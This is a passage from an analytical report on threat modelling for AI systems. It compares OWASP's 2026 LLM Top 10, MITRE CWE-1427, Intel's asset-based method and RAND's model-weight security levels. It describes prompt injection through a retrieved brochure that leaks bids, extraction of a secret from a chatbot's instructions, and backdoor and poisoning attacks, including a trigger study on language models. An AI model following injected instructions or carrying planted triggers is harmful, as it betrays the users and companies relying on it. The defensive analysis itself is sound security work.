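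The repair works because the program needs very little input from its user. A brochure, however, has to contain ordinary prose, and no simple pattern separates a product description from an instruction. MITRE rates cleaning user input as "High" in effectiveness. That looks too optimistic for free text, especially since the same entry says a model often has no way to recognize malicious language in a prompt. OWASP is more pessimistic. According to Respan, the 2026 list says that prompts have no clean equivalent of the parameterized query, which lets a program send a database its command and the user's data separately.

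MITRE's second example is an agent that tells jokes and has a secret token in its instructions. When a user asks about the token, the agent reveals it. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, then suggests redesigning the agent so that its instructions contain no secret. The redesign is much safer because it doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction to refuse. It also matches OWASP's advice under Hidden Context Exposure to assume that outsiders can discover anything in the hidden context.

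MITRE also advises testers to run each test several times, because a model's answers vary, and to repeat the tests whenever the model or its weights change.

A strict definition makes some cases harder to classify. MITRE tells analysts to make sure that the flaw lies in how the product generates its prompt. If the core problem is that the product trusted a third-party source it should not have, as can happen with indirect prompt injection, the root cause might be a different weakness. An analyst would have to consider carefully whether the brochure case fits, particularly because the entry's own description includes a warning about retrieval-augmented generation. OWASP's LLM01, by contrast, plainly includes retrieved content.

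CWE-1427 is therefore more useful to a developer reviewing code, and OWASP to one deciding what a chatbot may access. OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to expect that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

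Some OWASP entries are easier to act on than others. A developer who reads Unbounded Consumption can go straight to setting input limits, rate limits and a spending cap. Sensitive Information Disclosure lists many channels through which data can escape, including logs, the arguments a model passes to tools, and the timing of its responses. The list shows the developer where to look for a leak, but she still has to find its cause.

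### How OWASP ranked the entries

OWASP ranked the entries in earlier editions solely by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639, or 86 percent, had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

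The vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders argue that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgment. They think a quarter is enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

The example below shows how much a weight of one quarter can affect a ranking. The ranks are invented to fit the general pattern that OWASP reports. The score is a simple weighted average of the two ranks, and the lowest score ranks first.

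| Entry | Vote rank (invented) | Incident rank (invented) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 | 3.5 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 | 2.0 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 3 | 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 | 7.5 |

With these weights, an entry's score moves one place for every four places between its vote and incident ranks. Misinformation improves from 9 to 7.5, close to its real position of seventh. But the formula puts disclosure above prompt injection, the reverse of their order in the real list. Prompt injection would have come eleventh or lower on incidents alone, so its score can't be better than 3.5. The vote and incidents reportedly agree about disclosure, so if both ranked it second, it would have come first overall. OWASP probably combined something finer than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote,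 which would let an entry that won the vote by a wide margin keep more of its lead.

Whatever the exact formula, the result is hard to interpret. Advait Patel, a security engineer who also leads an OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about while the incidents show what has caused harm. A weighted average of the two is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't estimate any specific quantity, such as expected loss. A raw count of incidents also doesn't reflect severity, so a leaked canteen menu counts as much as a set of leaked bids. The ranking is best read as a rough guide to which entries deserve attention first, and whether an entry is fourth or fifth matters little.

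The practitioner vote and the incident data agreed on some entries, including disclosure, which stayed second, and Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third. They differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data.

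### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine quotes, it says that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could well be part of the explanation. Invicti goes further and calls the low count a measure of defensive spending. The count can't establish that, because it would also be low if nobody noticed the attacks or if someone filed them under another name.

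The explanation also does not fit well with other statements from the project. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to detect them. Defenders could still keep the number of incidents down by limiting what a manipulated model can access, but those limits are also the remedy for Excessive Agency, a category with plenty of recorded damage.

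Another explanation is that people file incidents under their consequence instead of their cause. For example, GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record names both the cause, prompt injection, and the consequence, disclosure, so a classifier that had to choose one OWASP category could defensibly choose either. MITRE's examples of the same weakness include an injection that made a server fetch an address the attacker chose and another that made a library run arbitrary code. OWASP's description of Improper Output Handling includes both consequences.

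How much this matters depends on how many labels each incident received. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset with more than 7,000 entries, allows several OWASP labels per record and has separate fields for the method of attack and the impact. Under that scheme, the GitLab case would count as both injection and disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers assigned only one label per incident, every injection they classified by its result would be missing from the LLM01 count.

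Few vulnerabilities are also recorded under CWE-1427; GCVE listed only 19 in August 2026. Even if OWASP's corpus included all of them, they would make up 0.3 percent of the incidents it sorted. The count is low partly because MITRE published the entry only in November 2024 and directs some indirect injections to other entries. Analysts may also have filed injections under older codes, such as the one for command injection. These reasons are unrelated to how well companies defend themselves.

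The choice of databases probably matters too. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, so it isn't suited to recording a single attack on one company's home-made chatbot. The company in the brochure case may never learn that it leaked anything. A false answer is much easier to notice, because the person it misled can report it without an investigation, and a database of AI harms is well suited to such reports. This mix of sources could therefore push prompt injection down and misinformation up.

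The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the incident count as misleading for injection but as a warning for misinformation, saying that wrong answers turn into wrong actions more often than voters assume. This may be right, since more applications now let a model's output trigger actions without a person checking it. But if reporting habits distort the injection count, they could also distort the misinformation count, and OWASP would need to show how many of the misinformation incidents involved damage to a system or a business.

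Some incidents may be mislabeled. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which also classifies incidents automatically, compared eight language models with expert human reviewers because the models might not be as consistent. OWASP's labels need the same comparison. The 1,075 incidents without enough detail could also matter if reports of injection tend to be vague about how the attacker got in.

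Filing by consequence is the best supported of these explanations, because documented cases show how it would happen. The defense effect has a plausible mechanism but no measurements to support it. One inexpensive test would be to sample a few hundred incidents labelled as disclosure, excessive agency or improper output handling, and have people reread them to see whether prompt injection was the cause. If it often was, OWASP would hardly need the defense effect to justify its high ranking of prompt injection, but if it seldom was, the case for the defense effect would be much stronger. Either way, OWASP has good reason to keep prompt injection near the top, since both explanations imply that the count is too low.

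### From an entry to its controls

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces these links with one appendix that maps all ten entries to nine frameworks and names the version of each framework. Naming the version is useful for a catalogue like ATLAS, which changes every month.

Most of the nine don't lead directly to controls. Five are lists of threats or weaknesses: ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, and OWASP's lists for agents and for data security. Two are NIST documents on managing AI risk, and one is an OWASP system for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. Only the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is a catalogue of controls. NIST SP 800-53 is not among the nine, so an assessor at a US agency would need another route to its controls, for instance from OWASP to ATLAS and then to SAFE-AI.

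OWASP published a larger mapping on 1 September. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 entries from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). OWASP loosely calls all 51 entries "vulnerabilities" and everything they map to "controls", although ATLAS mostly contains attacker techniques and the AI Act imposes legal duties. An earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, covered three lists and 17 frameworks. If every entry had one link to each framework, the new version would have 1,275 links to keep up to date. Each link needs to specify whether the control prevents the threat, limits the damage or merely concerns the same subject.

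Excessive Agency is the easiest entry to trace from threat to control because OWASP divides it into three root causes. The examples come from Respan's summary. The last column pairs each fix with an SP 800-53 control with a similar purpose, but OWASP's own crosswalk may pair them differently.

| Root cause | Example | Repair | Similar SP 800-53 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool that only needs to read a mailbox can also send mail | Remove the sending function | CM-7 least functionality |
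| Excessive permissions | A read-only integration uses an account that can also change and delete records | Give it an account that can only read | AC-6 least privilege |
| Excessive autonomy | A high-impact action runs without anyone confirming it | Have ordinary code outside the model check the request before it runs | AC-3 access enforcement |

An assessor can verify all three repairs without querying the model, by reading the tool's list of functions, looking up the account's permissions, and trying a forbidden request to see whether the code rejects it. The repairs also work whether the model was manipulated or made a mistake.

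Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to this approach. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also restricts its ability to find and close its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that doesn't exist yet. His objection has some force against the third repair, which requires somebody to decide beforehand which actions need a check. It is weak against the first two because they don't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent whose account lacks permission to delete records can't delete them, whatever it tries.

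CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, has less complete links to defenses. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, has a page for this weakness but lists no related defenses there, so a developer has to rely on the mitigations in the CWE entry.

Teams that already use OWASP's identifiers need to check which year's list each one comes from before they can use these mappings. The number in an OWASP identifier is the entry's rank, and eight of the ten entries changed rank in 2026. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A team that recorded "LLM06" without a year could set spending limits when it should have reduced permissions. MITRE avoids this problem by giving each ATLAS technique a number that doesn't depend on its importance.

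### What a top ten leaves out

OWASP says the initiative exists to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks, so the list was never meant to be complete. A team with limited time can use it to decide where to begin, but it doesn't show how serious the eleventh risk is or how close that risk came to inclusion.

If prompt injection, OWASP's first-ranked risk, would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, then at least ten other categories had more recorded incidents. The published list has only nine other entries, so at least one of those categories has no entry of its own.

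The list may still have an "other" category under another name. Respan reports that OWASP widened existing entries in 2026 instead of adding thin new ones. Instructions hidden in images or audio went into Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants went into Improper Output Handling. This keeps the list short but makes gaps harder to see, because an entry as broad as Supply Chain can absorb almost any problem that arrives from outside. Gaps would be easier to see if OWASP published how many of the 6,639 incidents fitted none of the ten entries, with examples.

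OWASP's list covers some things that ATLAS omits, such as problems that can occur without an attacker. These include Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption, since an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget by itself. But the list leaves many risks of autonomous systems to the agentic list, whose coverage researchers have scored separately.

A team can also introduce its own gaps when it tests an application against the ten entries. Respan recommends naming the feature that makes each entry possible, such as the retrieval system for LLM09 or the tools for LLM03. If no feature matches an entry, either the risk doesn't apply or the team has overlooked part of its application. Testing for Supply Chain and for Data and Model Poisoning requires examining how the company obtained and built its model, so a tester who could only chat with the application should report those two entries as untested.

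## Intel's asset method: eight assets and nine attacker capabilities

A company that buys its model from a supplier usually can't see how the supplier trained it, so it can't check that stage for OWASP's flaws or ATLAS's techniques. In 2025, researchers at Intel published a method that accounts for this limit. A team using the method first identifies the parts of an AI system that need protection, then assesses how much control an adversary could gain over each, and only then considers known attacks.

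The researchers sort the parts into eight asset types.

| Asset type | Examples | What feeds into it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's prompt, retrieved passages, descriptions of tools and their results | Often another model's output |
| Outputs | Generated text, error messages, requests to tools | Inputs and model parameters |
| Output details | Confidence scores, the sources of an answer | Inputs, outputs and model parameters |
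| Datasets | Training, validation and retrieval data | Raw data and other datasets |
| Model parameters | Weights, and the temporary values a model computes while it runs | Training data and validation results |
| Validation criteria | The thresholds and rules a model must satisfy | Validation data |
| Validation results | Accuracy figures, recommended changes | Validation criteria |
| Hyperparameters | The model's architecture, the learning rate, rules for selecting data | Validation results |

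Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose. Someone who falsifies validation results can lead developers to choose worse settings. The validation types also cover monitoring after release.

Security teams usually record whether an attack breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability. Intel's method divides these three categories into nine attacker capabilities: four ways to read an asset (confidentiality), four ways to write to it (integrity), and one capability for availability.

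| Capability | What the adversary can do | What it also gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | Nothing |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | Nothing |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Everything except monitor |
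| Make limited changes | Change a part of it, or change it under constraints | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the added data only |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | Nothing |

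The last column doesn't rank the capabilities on a single scale from weak to strong. For example, an adversary may be able to read a whole dataset without being able to change part of it, or the reverse. Some of the implications are deliberately cautious. The researchers assume that anyone who can change an asset freely can also read it, although a program may have permission to overwrite a file that it can't read. A team can then rule out an implied capability when it has a reason to, instead of having to discover each one separately.

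"Contribute" is the most useful addition. It means adding data to a store without reading or altering what is already there. An outsider who can only add text can still change what an AI system does, because a model learns from its training data and may follow instructions in its input. The researchers point out that this capability makes prompt injection and some poisoning attacks possible. In ordinary software, the same capability is often harmless. For example, anyone can email a company without breaching its mail server.

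### How control weakens as it spreads

An adversary often controls only one component of an asset. Suppose a developer builds a training set from two sources. The adversary controls the first source but can make only subtle changes, because people inspect its data while labelling it. The adversary can't change the second source. Over the dataset as a whole, this amounts to the ability to contribute.

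Control also weakens as it passes from one asset to another derived from it. Someone who can change a training set at will can influence the resulting model but can't set its weights to chosen values, and someone who controls a model's input influences but doesn't fully control its output. The ability to read an asset weakens in the same way. Because a model memorizes some of its training data, someone who studies its answers can indirectly inspect the training set. A capability doesn't weaken when one model's output goes straight into another model. For example, whoever controls a chatbot's answers also controls the input to its guardrail, a filter that checks those answers.

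The brochure attack passes through several of these steps. The supplier can only contribute to the document store, because it can write anything in the brochure but can't read the company's other documents. When the search system retrieves the brochure, the supplier also contributes to the model's input and, through it, influences the answer. The buyer's browser then sends part of that answer to the supplier's server, which lets the supplier partially inspect the bids.

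The researchers don't give an exact rule for how much a capability weakens. They write that arbitrary changes to some of the raw data become limited changes to the dataset. But in their prompt injection example, arbitrary changes to a tool's description become only a contribution to the prompt, even though the adversary fully controls one part in both cases. They may be distinguishing between altering existing data and adding new data, but two analysts could easily choose different labels. The choice matters because making limited changes implies some ability to read the asset, while contributing doesn't.

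### Matching attacks to a system

The method has two phases and a final step for choosing mitigations. In the first phase, the team maps the "adversary footprint", a list of every asset and the capabilities an adversary could gain over it. It works through each stage of the system's life, such as data collection, training and deployment, and uses its existing security analysis to identify what each vulnerability would give an adversary. Where an insider could gain more than a remote attacker, the team records the two separately.

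The stages matter because each one requires different access to the same asset. A training program has to read the dataset but not write to it, and a deployed model has to read its weights but not write to them, so the team can forbid writing in both cases.

The team can't examine what happened to an asset before it arrived from a supplier, so the method has them write down and justify assumptions about what an adversary could have done to it. They can base the justification on records of the asset's origin, the producer's reputation, or wide use and study by others. Two products that use the same model can share these assumptions, because the assumptions concern how the supplier made the model. The consequences still have to be worked out for each product.

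The second phase uses a knowledge base of attacks. Each entry lists the assets an attacker has to compromise and the weakest capability that is enough for each one. An attack is in scope if, for every requirement, the footprint contains the same capability over the same asset or one that implies it. Otherwise, the attack is out of scope, and the failed requirement is recorded as the reason.

This separation saves work because neither list has to change when the other does. A company that studied 40 attacks in each of 5 products would need 200 analyses. With Intel's method, it would need 5 footprints and 40 attack descriptions, which software could compare. The researchers report having built an engine for the comparison, but their knowledge base was still in development when they published.

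The rule as printed checks whether some capability in the footprint meets each requirement, but not whether one adversary holds them all. If an employee can alter the training data and a stranger can submit inputs, the rule will put an attack that needs both capabilities in scope, even though neither person could carry it out alone. The researchers expect analysts to separate the adversaries afterwards. These false alarms are safer than missed attacks, but a team with many kinds of users could get a lot of them.

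### The backdoor example

The researchers work through an attack on a company that uses an image classifier to screen advertisements for racist or extremist content. The attacker wants the classifier to accept such an ad as benign. The attacker first adds images labeled "benign" to the training set. These images contain a trigger, which can be visual noise too faint for people to notice. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker then overlays the trigger on a racist ad and submits it.

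The attacker must be able to contribute to the training dataset and make limited changes to the inference inputs, which are the inputs the model receives in use. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data still needs to buy advertising space to use it, and adding noise to an ad only makes the picture slightly worse if the attacker hasn't altered the training data. A successful attacker can influence the output, but only for images with the trigger and only towards the chosen label.

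The researchers found the first requirement by comparing four ways to corrupt training data.

| Method | Capability over the training data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add the trigger to images in a public dataset that the victim uses | Make limited changes | The changes must escape notice |
| Alter images during collection or in storage | Make limited changes | The changes must escape notice, and they persist until someone restores an older copy |
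| Alter images just before training, for instance through a compromised software library | Make arbitrary changes | Developers seldom save or review this temporary data |
| Submit harmless-looking images to a system that collects data for training | Contribute | The attacker never reads or changes anyone else's data |

The fourth method sets the minimum because it requires the least, and it doesn't require a break-in. If an advertising platform retrains its classifier on the ads that customers submit, every customer can contribute to the training set. Customers can also change their own ads however they like, so they can make the limited changes that the second requirement calls for. The backdoor is therefore in scope, but it wouldn't be if the platform trained only on images that it had made itself and protected against tampering.

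An entry whose minimum is too high can hide an attack. If its author had known only the first three methods, the entry would have listed limited changes to the training data as the minimum. The comparison would then have shown the advertising platform as safe from the attack, because its customers can only contribute. Researchers often publish new versions of attacks that need less access than earlier ones, so somebody has to keep lowering the minimums. In one respect an outdated entry is worse than a missing one, because it gives the team a written reason to ignore the attack.

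There is good evidence that an attacker can plant some backdoors in language models just by contributing training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack did not work with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

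Gibberish is a fairly mild result, and leading models may be too different from these for the number to apply to them. But Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened this behavior.

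These results are a reason not to rely on a supplier's reputation. A large AI company may protect its servers well and still train its models on public web pages, which outsiders can edit. A cautious team should assume that outsiders could have contributed to any such model's training data, unless the supplier has evidence to the contrary. Under that assumption, the backdoor's first requirement is met, so the decision depends on whether an attacker can get the trigger into an input, which an attacker can do with a public chatbot by typing it.

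### Choosing mitigations

Removing either requirement stops the attack, but the defender has to block every way an attacker could gain that capability. For example, securing the storage system doesn't protect the training data if customers can still submit images to it.

The researchers also suggest that the company could check the classifier's decision against a second model or a source that doesn't use AI, such as a laser sensor in a self-driving car. This leaves both requirements in place and may be much cheaper than retraining the model. The attack would still count as in scope, because the comparison covers only what the attacker can do, not what happens to the output afterwards. The team therefore has to record elsewhere that it has dealt with the threat.

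The selection of mitigations is the least developed part of the method. The researchers provide pseudocode for mapping the footprint and for the comparison, but not for choosing mitigations. Their worked examples name controls such as data validation, isolated environments and restricted commands, but don't link them to a catalogue like NIST SP 800-53.

### A grid of 72 questions

Eight asset types and nine capabilities make 72 pairs. The researchers don't print them as a grid, but a team can draw one and ask, for each cell, who could gain that capability over that asset. An empty cell marks a pair the team hasn't considered. A team can't check ATLAS for gaps this way, because nobody knows how many techniques it should contain. The grid also gives the team nine specific questions about each asset, which supplies some of what Shostack found missing from lists of assets.

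Filling in the 72 cells takes less work than it might seem, because a team that finds an adversary can make arbitrary changes to an asset has filled eight of the nine cells in that asset's row. A product may need several grids, though. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small company's system that turns customers' emails into market reports. Three of its ten processes use a language model, and a grid for each of those three would make 216 cells in total. Many of the answers would be the same, and the team would have to rely on assumptions for a model hosted by a cloud provider.

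The grid would have helped the analysts in the brochure case, who forgot to list the chatbot. It has a row for inputs whether or not they remember the chatbot, so they would have had to ask who can contribute inputs. The answer includes anyone whose document an employee might file.

Even a complete grid covers only eight types of asset, and the researchers' second example includes assets outside that list. The example is an AI agent that writes and tests code in the programming language Rust. Its assets include the environment where the agent runs commands, the credentials for a private software registry, and the user's code, which don't fit neatly among the eight types. The most serious attack in the example tricks the agent into downloading a malicious package that has the same name as an internal one. The attack requires, among other things, write access to a project file and the ability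 to start a build, and starting a build isn't one of the nine capabilities.

The eight assets also leave out computing power. An attacker can run up a company's bill with endless queries without reading, changing or withholding any of them. A team using only the grid could miss this problem, which OWASP lists as Unbounded Consumption. The grid also has no place for a false answer that nobody caused deliberately, since every cell describes something an adversary can do.

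Some rows are too broad. The dataset row, for example, covers both training data and the documents a chatbot searches. A team that writes only "dataset: contribute" for the brochure case might therefore match it to the backdoor attack, whose requirement concerns training data. The team should say which dataset it means in every entry, to avoid the same confusion that the word "poisoning" causes.

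Even a grid with the right rows would cover every capability but not every attack. A team can't tell from "contribute to the training data" whether the result will be a backdoor, a less accurate model or nothing. It learns this from the knowledge base, which, like ATLAS, misses attacks that nobody has described. But once somebody publishes such an attack, the team can quickly find out which of its products are exposed.

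An earlier asset-centric method also relies on existing threat catalogues, so starting from assets changes how a team searches known attacks but doesn't add new ones. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes ThreatFinderAI, a tool that reads the assets from a system diagram and looks up threats to them in ATLAS, OWASP's AI Exchange and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The tool can therefore miss threats that these sources omit, and its designers acknowledge that they can't prove its threats are complete.

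### The Enterprise RAG case study

Intel's researchers applied the method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source design for retrieval-augmented generation systems used by companies. Users log in through an authentication layer, and a gateway controls the traffic between the interface and the services behind it. Filters called LLM Guards check content before the system builds the prompt and after the model answers.

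The researchers identify seven assets: the source documents, the model that converts text into vectors, the vector database, the language model, its fine-tuning data, users' queries and the generated responses. They name three potential vulnerabilities. Someone might get past the authentication and manipulate requests at the gateway, extract data from the vector database, or get a malicious prompt past the guards. They conclude that the database and the documents are well protected, that clever prompts could bypass the guards, and that mitigation should focus on that risk.

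The conclusion is plausible but not surprising, since filters for language models have a reputation for letting some attacks through. The case study doesn't report an attempted attack, so it can't show whether the guards were the weakest part. It also doesn't include a full footprint or the results of the comparison, though these steps distinguish the method from others. The stated requirements for a jailbreak are control over the query, the ability to bypass the guard, and access to the unfiltered answer. The second requirement nearly restates the attack, and it isn't one of the nine capabilities.

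The researchers list data poisoning and prompt injection among the possible attacks on this design, but their jailbreak example starts with a user's query. The brochure attack would be a harder test because its instruction is hidden in a document, and strong access controls won't stop an employee from filing that document. If the first guard checks only the user's question, before the system adds the retrieved passages, it won't detect the hidden instruction. A team using the method should therefore ask separately about each source of text in the prompt.

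The researchers contrast the method with ATLAS but don't test the two on the same system. They argue that a team using ATLAS has to work through each attack step by step for every product, which becomes harder as the catalogue grows. The argument is reasonable, but they give no figures for how long either method takes or how many threats it misses. They recommend using both, which makes sense because ATLAS could supply attacks for the knowledge base.

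They also claim too much when they describe their work as the first bottom-up approach to threat modeling for AI, meaning that it starts from assets instead of attacks. ThreatFinderAI came out the year before, and four of the eight studies that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues selected in a literature review add assets to a diagram of the system's data flows. Intel's method isn't among the eight, but that is little evidence of its quality because the search took place in June 2025.

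Intel's method adds a graded list of attacker capabilities. ThreatFinderAI suggests threats based on an asset's type and life-cycle stage, and the user discards the irrelevant ones. In a case study at a law firm, the tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of customer data, and the user removed the three that applied only during model development. Intel's comparison could also remove threats that need more access than an adversary can get, provided the team has recorded that access correctly.

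### Can specialists contribute without AI expertise?

The researchers claim that security specialists can contribute to the analysis without knowing much about AI. Their example is a hardware expert who studies fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip so that it makes errors. The expert can report that an attacker could temporarily change a model's weights while it runs, but may not know what that could do to the model. The knowledge base then links that capability to an evasion attack, which makes a model misjudge an input.

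The division of labour is sensible because hardware experts already know what an attacker can read or write, and an AI specialist has to describe each attack only once. But someone with AI expertise still has to write the knowledge base and keep it up to date. Until a good shared one exists, a company without an AI specialist will get little from its footprint.

The hardware expert also has to choose the right label, which is hard even in this example. A temporary change to the weights sounds like "make limited changes", but the definition of "influence" lists fault injection as one way to obtain it. Influence doesn't imply limited changes, so if the expert recorded influence and an attack required limited changes, the comparison would miss the attack. A few worked examples for each capability would probably help more than longer definitions.

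The researchers report no trial with such specialists. The nearest evidence comes from a workshop in which von der Assen and colleagues asked seven people to find threats to a healthcare platform with ThreatFinderAI. None of the seven reported any cybersecurity knowledge, so the workshop tested the opposite of Intel's case. Four found every relevant threat, according to experts who had analysed the platform beforehand. The four included both participants with practical AI experience, but only one (a pharmacist) of the three with little or no understanding of AI.

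Seven people are too few to settle how much AI knowledge matters. The task was also easier than finding threats from scratch. The tool's collection of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had identified, so participants had to recognize the right answers among those it offered. Intel's hardware expert has to judge what an attacker could do before the software offers anything. A direct test would give several hardware and software specialists the same system, have each fill in the footprint separately, and count how often their labels agree.

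## RAND's list of ways to steal model weights

Intel's method has a team consider eight types of asset, whereas *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only one, the weights of a frontier model (a model at least as capable as the best of its time). The report covers one danger, that somebody steals, copies or mimics those weights. RAND, a US non-profit that does policy research, wrote it for security teams at the companies that train such models and for policymakers who deal with those companies.

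RAND singled out the weights partly because someone who steals them avoids the cost of training, along with the work of gathering data and improving algorithms. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the price of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

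The weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. They take up terabytes, so they are hard to copy unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the company doesn't have sole control of it. Most work with the weights doesn't require free access to the whole file, so the company can put a copy-resistant interface in front of it.

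### The 38 attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups. It counts a method as an attack vector if it brings a thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other methods to steal them.

| Group | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company hasn't patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
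| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption it relies on |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that a computer gives off |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB stick in the car park |
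| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software the company builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the 38 methods on RAND's list are specific to AI. Most of the others would work against any valuable file, and 12 belong to the groups for physical access and human intelligence. ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI systems, so a team using it alone would get little warning about bribery or burglary. RAND's list includes both because it starts from the weights and covers different ways to reach them, whether or not they involve AI.

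RAND also used a different standard of evidence from ATLAS. It accepted a vector if it found a successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses that aren't public. The last rule lets in methods that intelligence agencies keep secret, which a list based on published cases would miss, but outsiders can't check those entries.

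The nine groups don't follow a single principle. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up that reuses the groups, acknowledges that some are named for the attacker's target, some for the method and some for the access required. An attack in which a bribed cleaner plugs a device into a server therefore belongs in two groups.

### Grading attackers and setting security levels

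The list includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, so it would be unrealistic to expect every company to defend against every entry. RAND therefore grades attackers by their resources, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and defines a security level for each grade. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures at the matching level |
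|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: access controls, multifactor authentication |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights stored only on servers, copies monitored |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | SL3: copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of security |
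| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| OC5 | Top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion | SL5: storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND asked experts how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The resulting table uses scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, plus any defense that the vector is meant to overcome. They measure the chance of getting closer to the weights, which is higher than the chance of stealing them.

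A measure against a vector then goes into the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1. For example, even amateurs score 3 for social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack), so defenses against it start at SL1. RAND's table shows nine vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. These vectors include planting a job candidate and getting past electronic locks and cameras. A company aiming only for SL3 can leave dedicated defenses against them until later.

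RAND uses the asset to set the list's scope, attack vectors as the entries, and attacker grades to determine how much protection is enough. It doesn't tell a company which grade to prepare for. That depends on the company's judgment of how much damage a stolen model could do, so the company has to consider harm before using the list.

The cut-off at a score of 1 somewhat understates the risk. An attack with a 15 percent chance of success falls below it, but five independent attempts have a 56 percent chance of at least one success. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the total risk, and this matters most for the lower grades because there are so many amateurs. RAND also adjusted the levels after consulting experts, so they don't follow the scores exactly. For instance, amateurs score 2 for finding a less secure copy of sensitive data, yet monitoring of copies begins only at SL2.

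### A side-channel attack at SL4 and SL5

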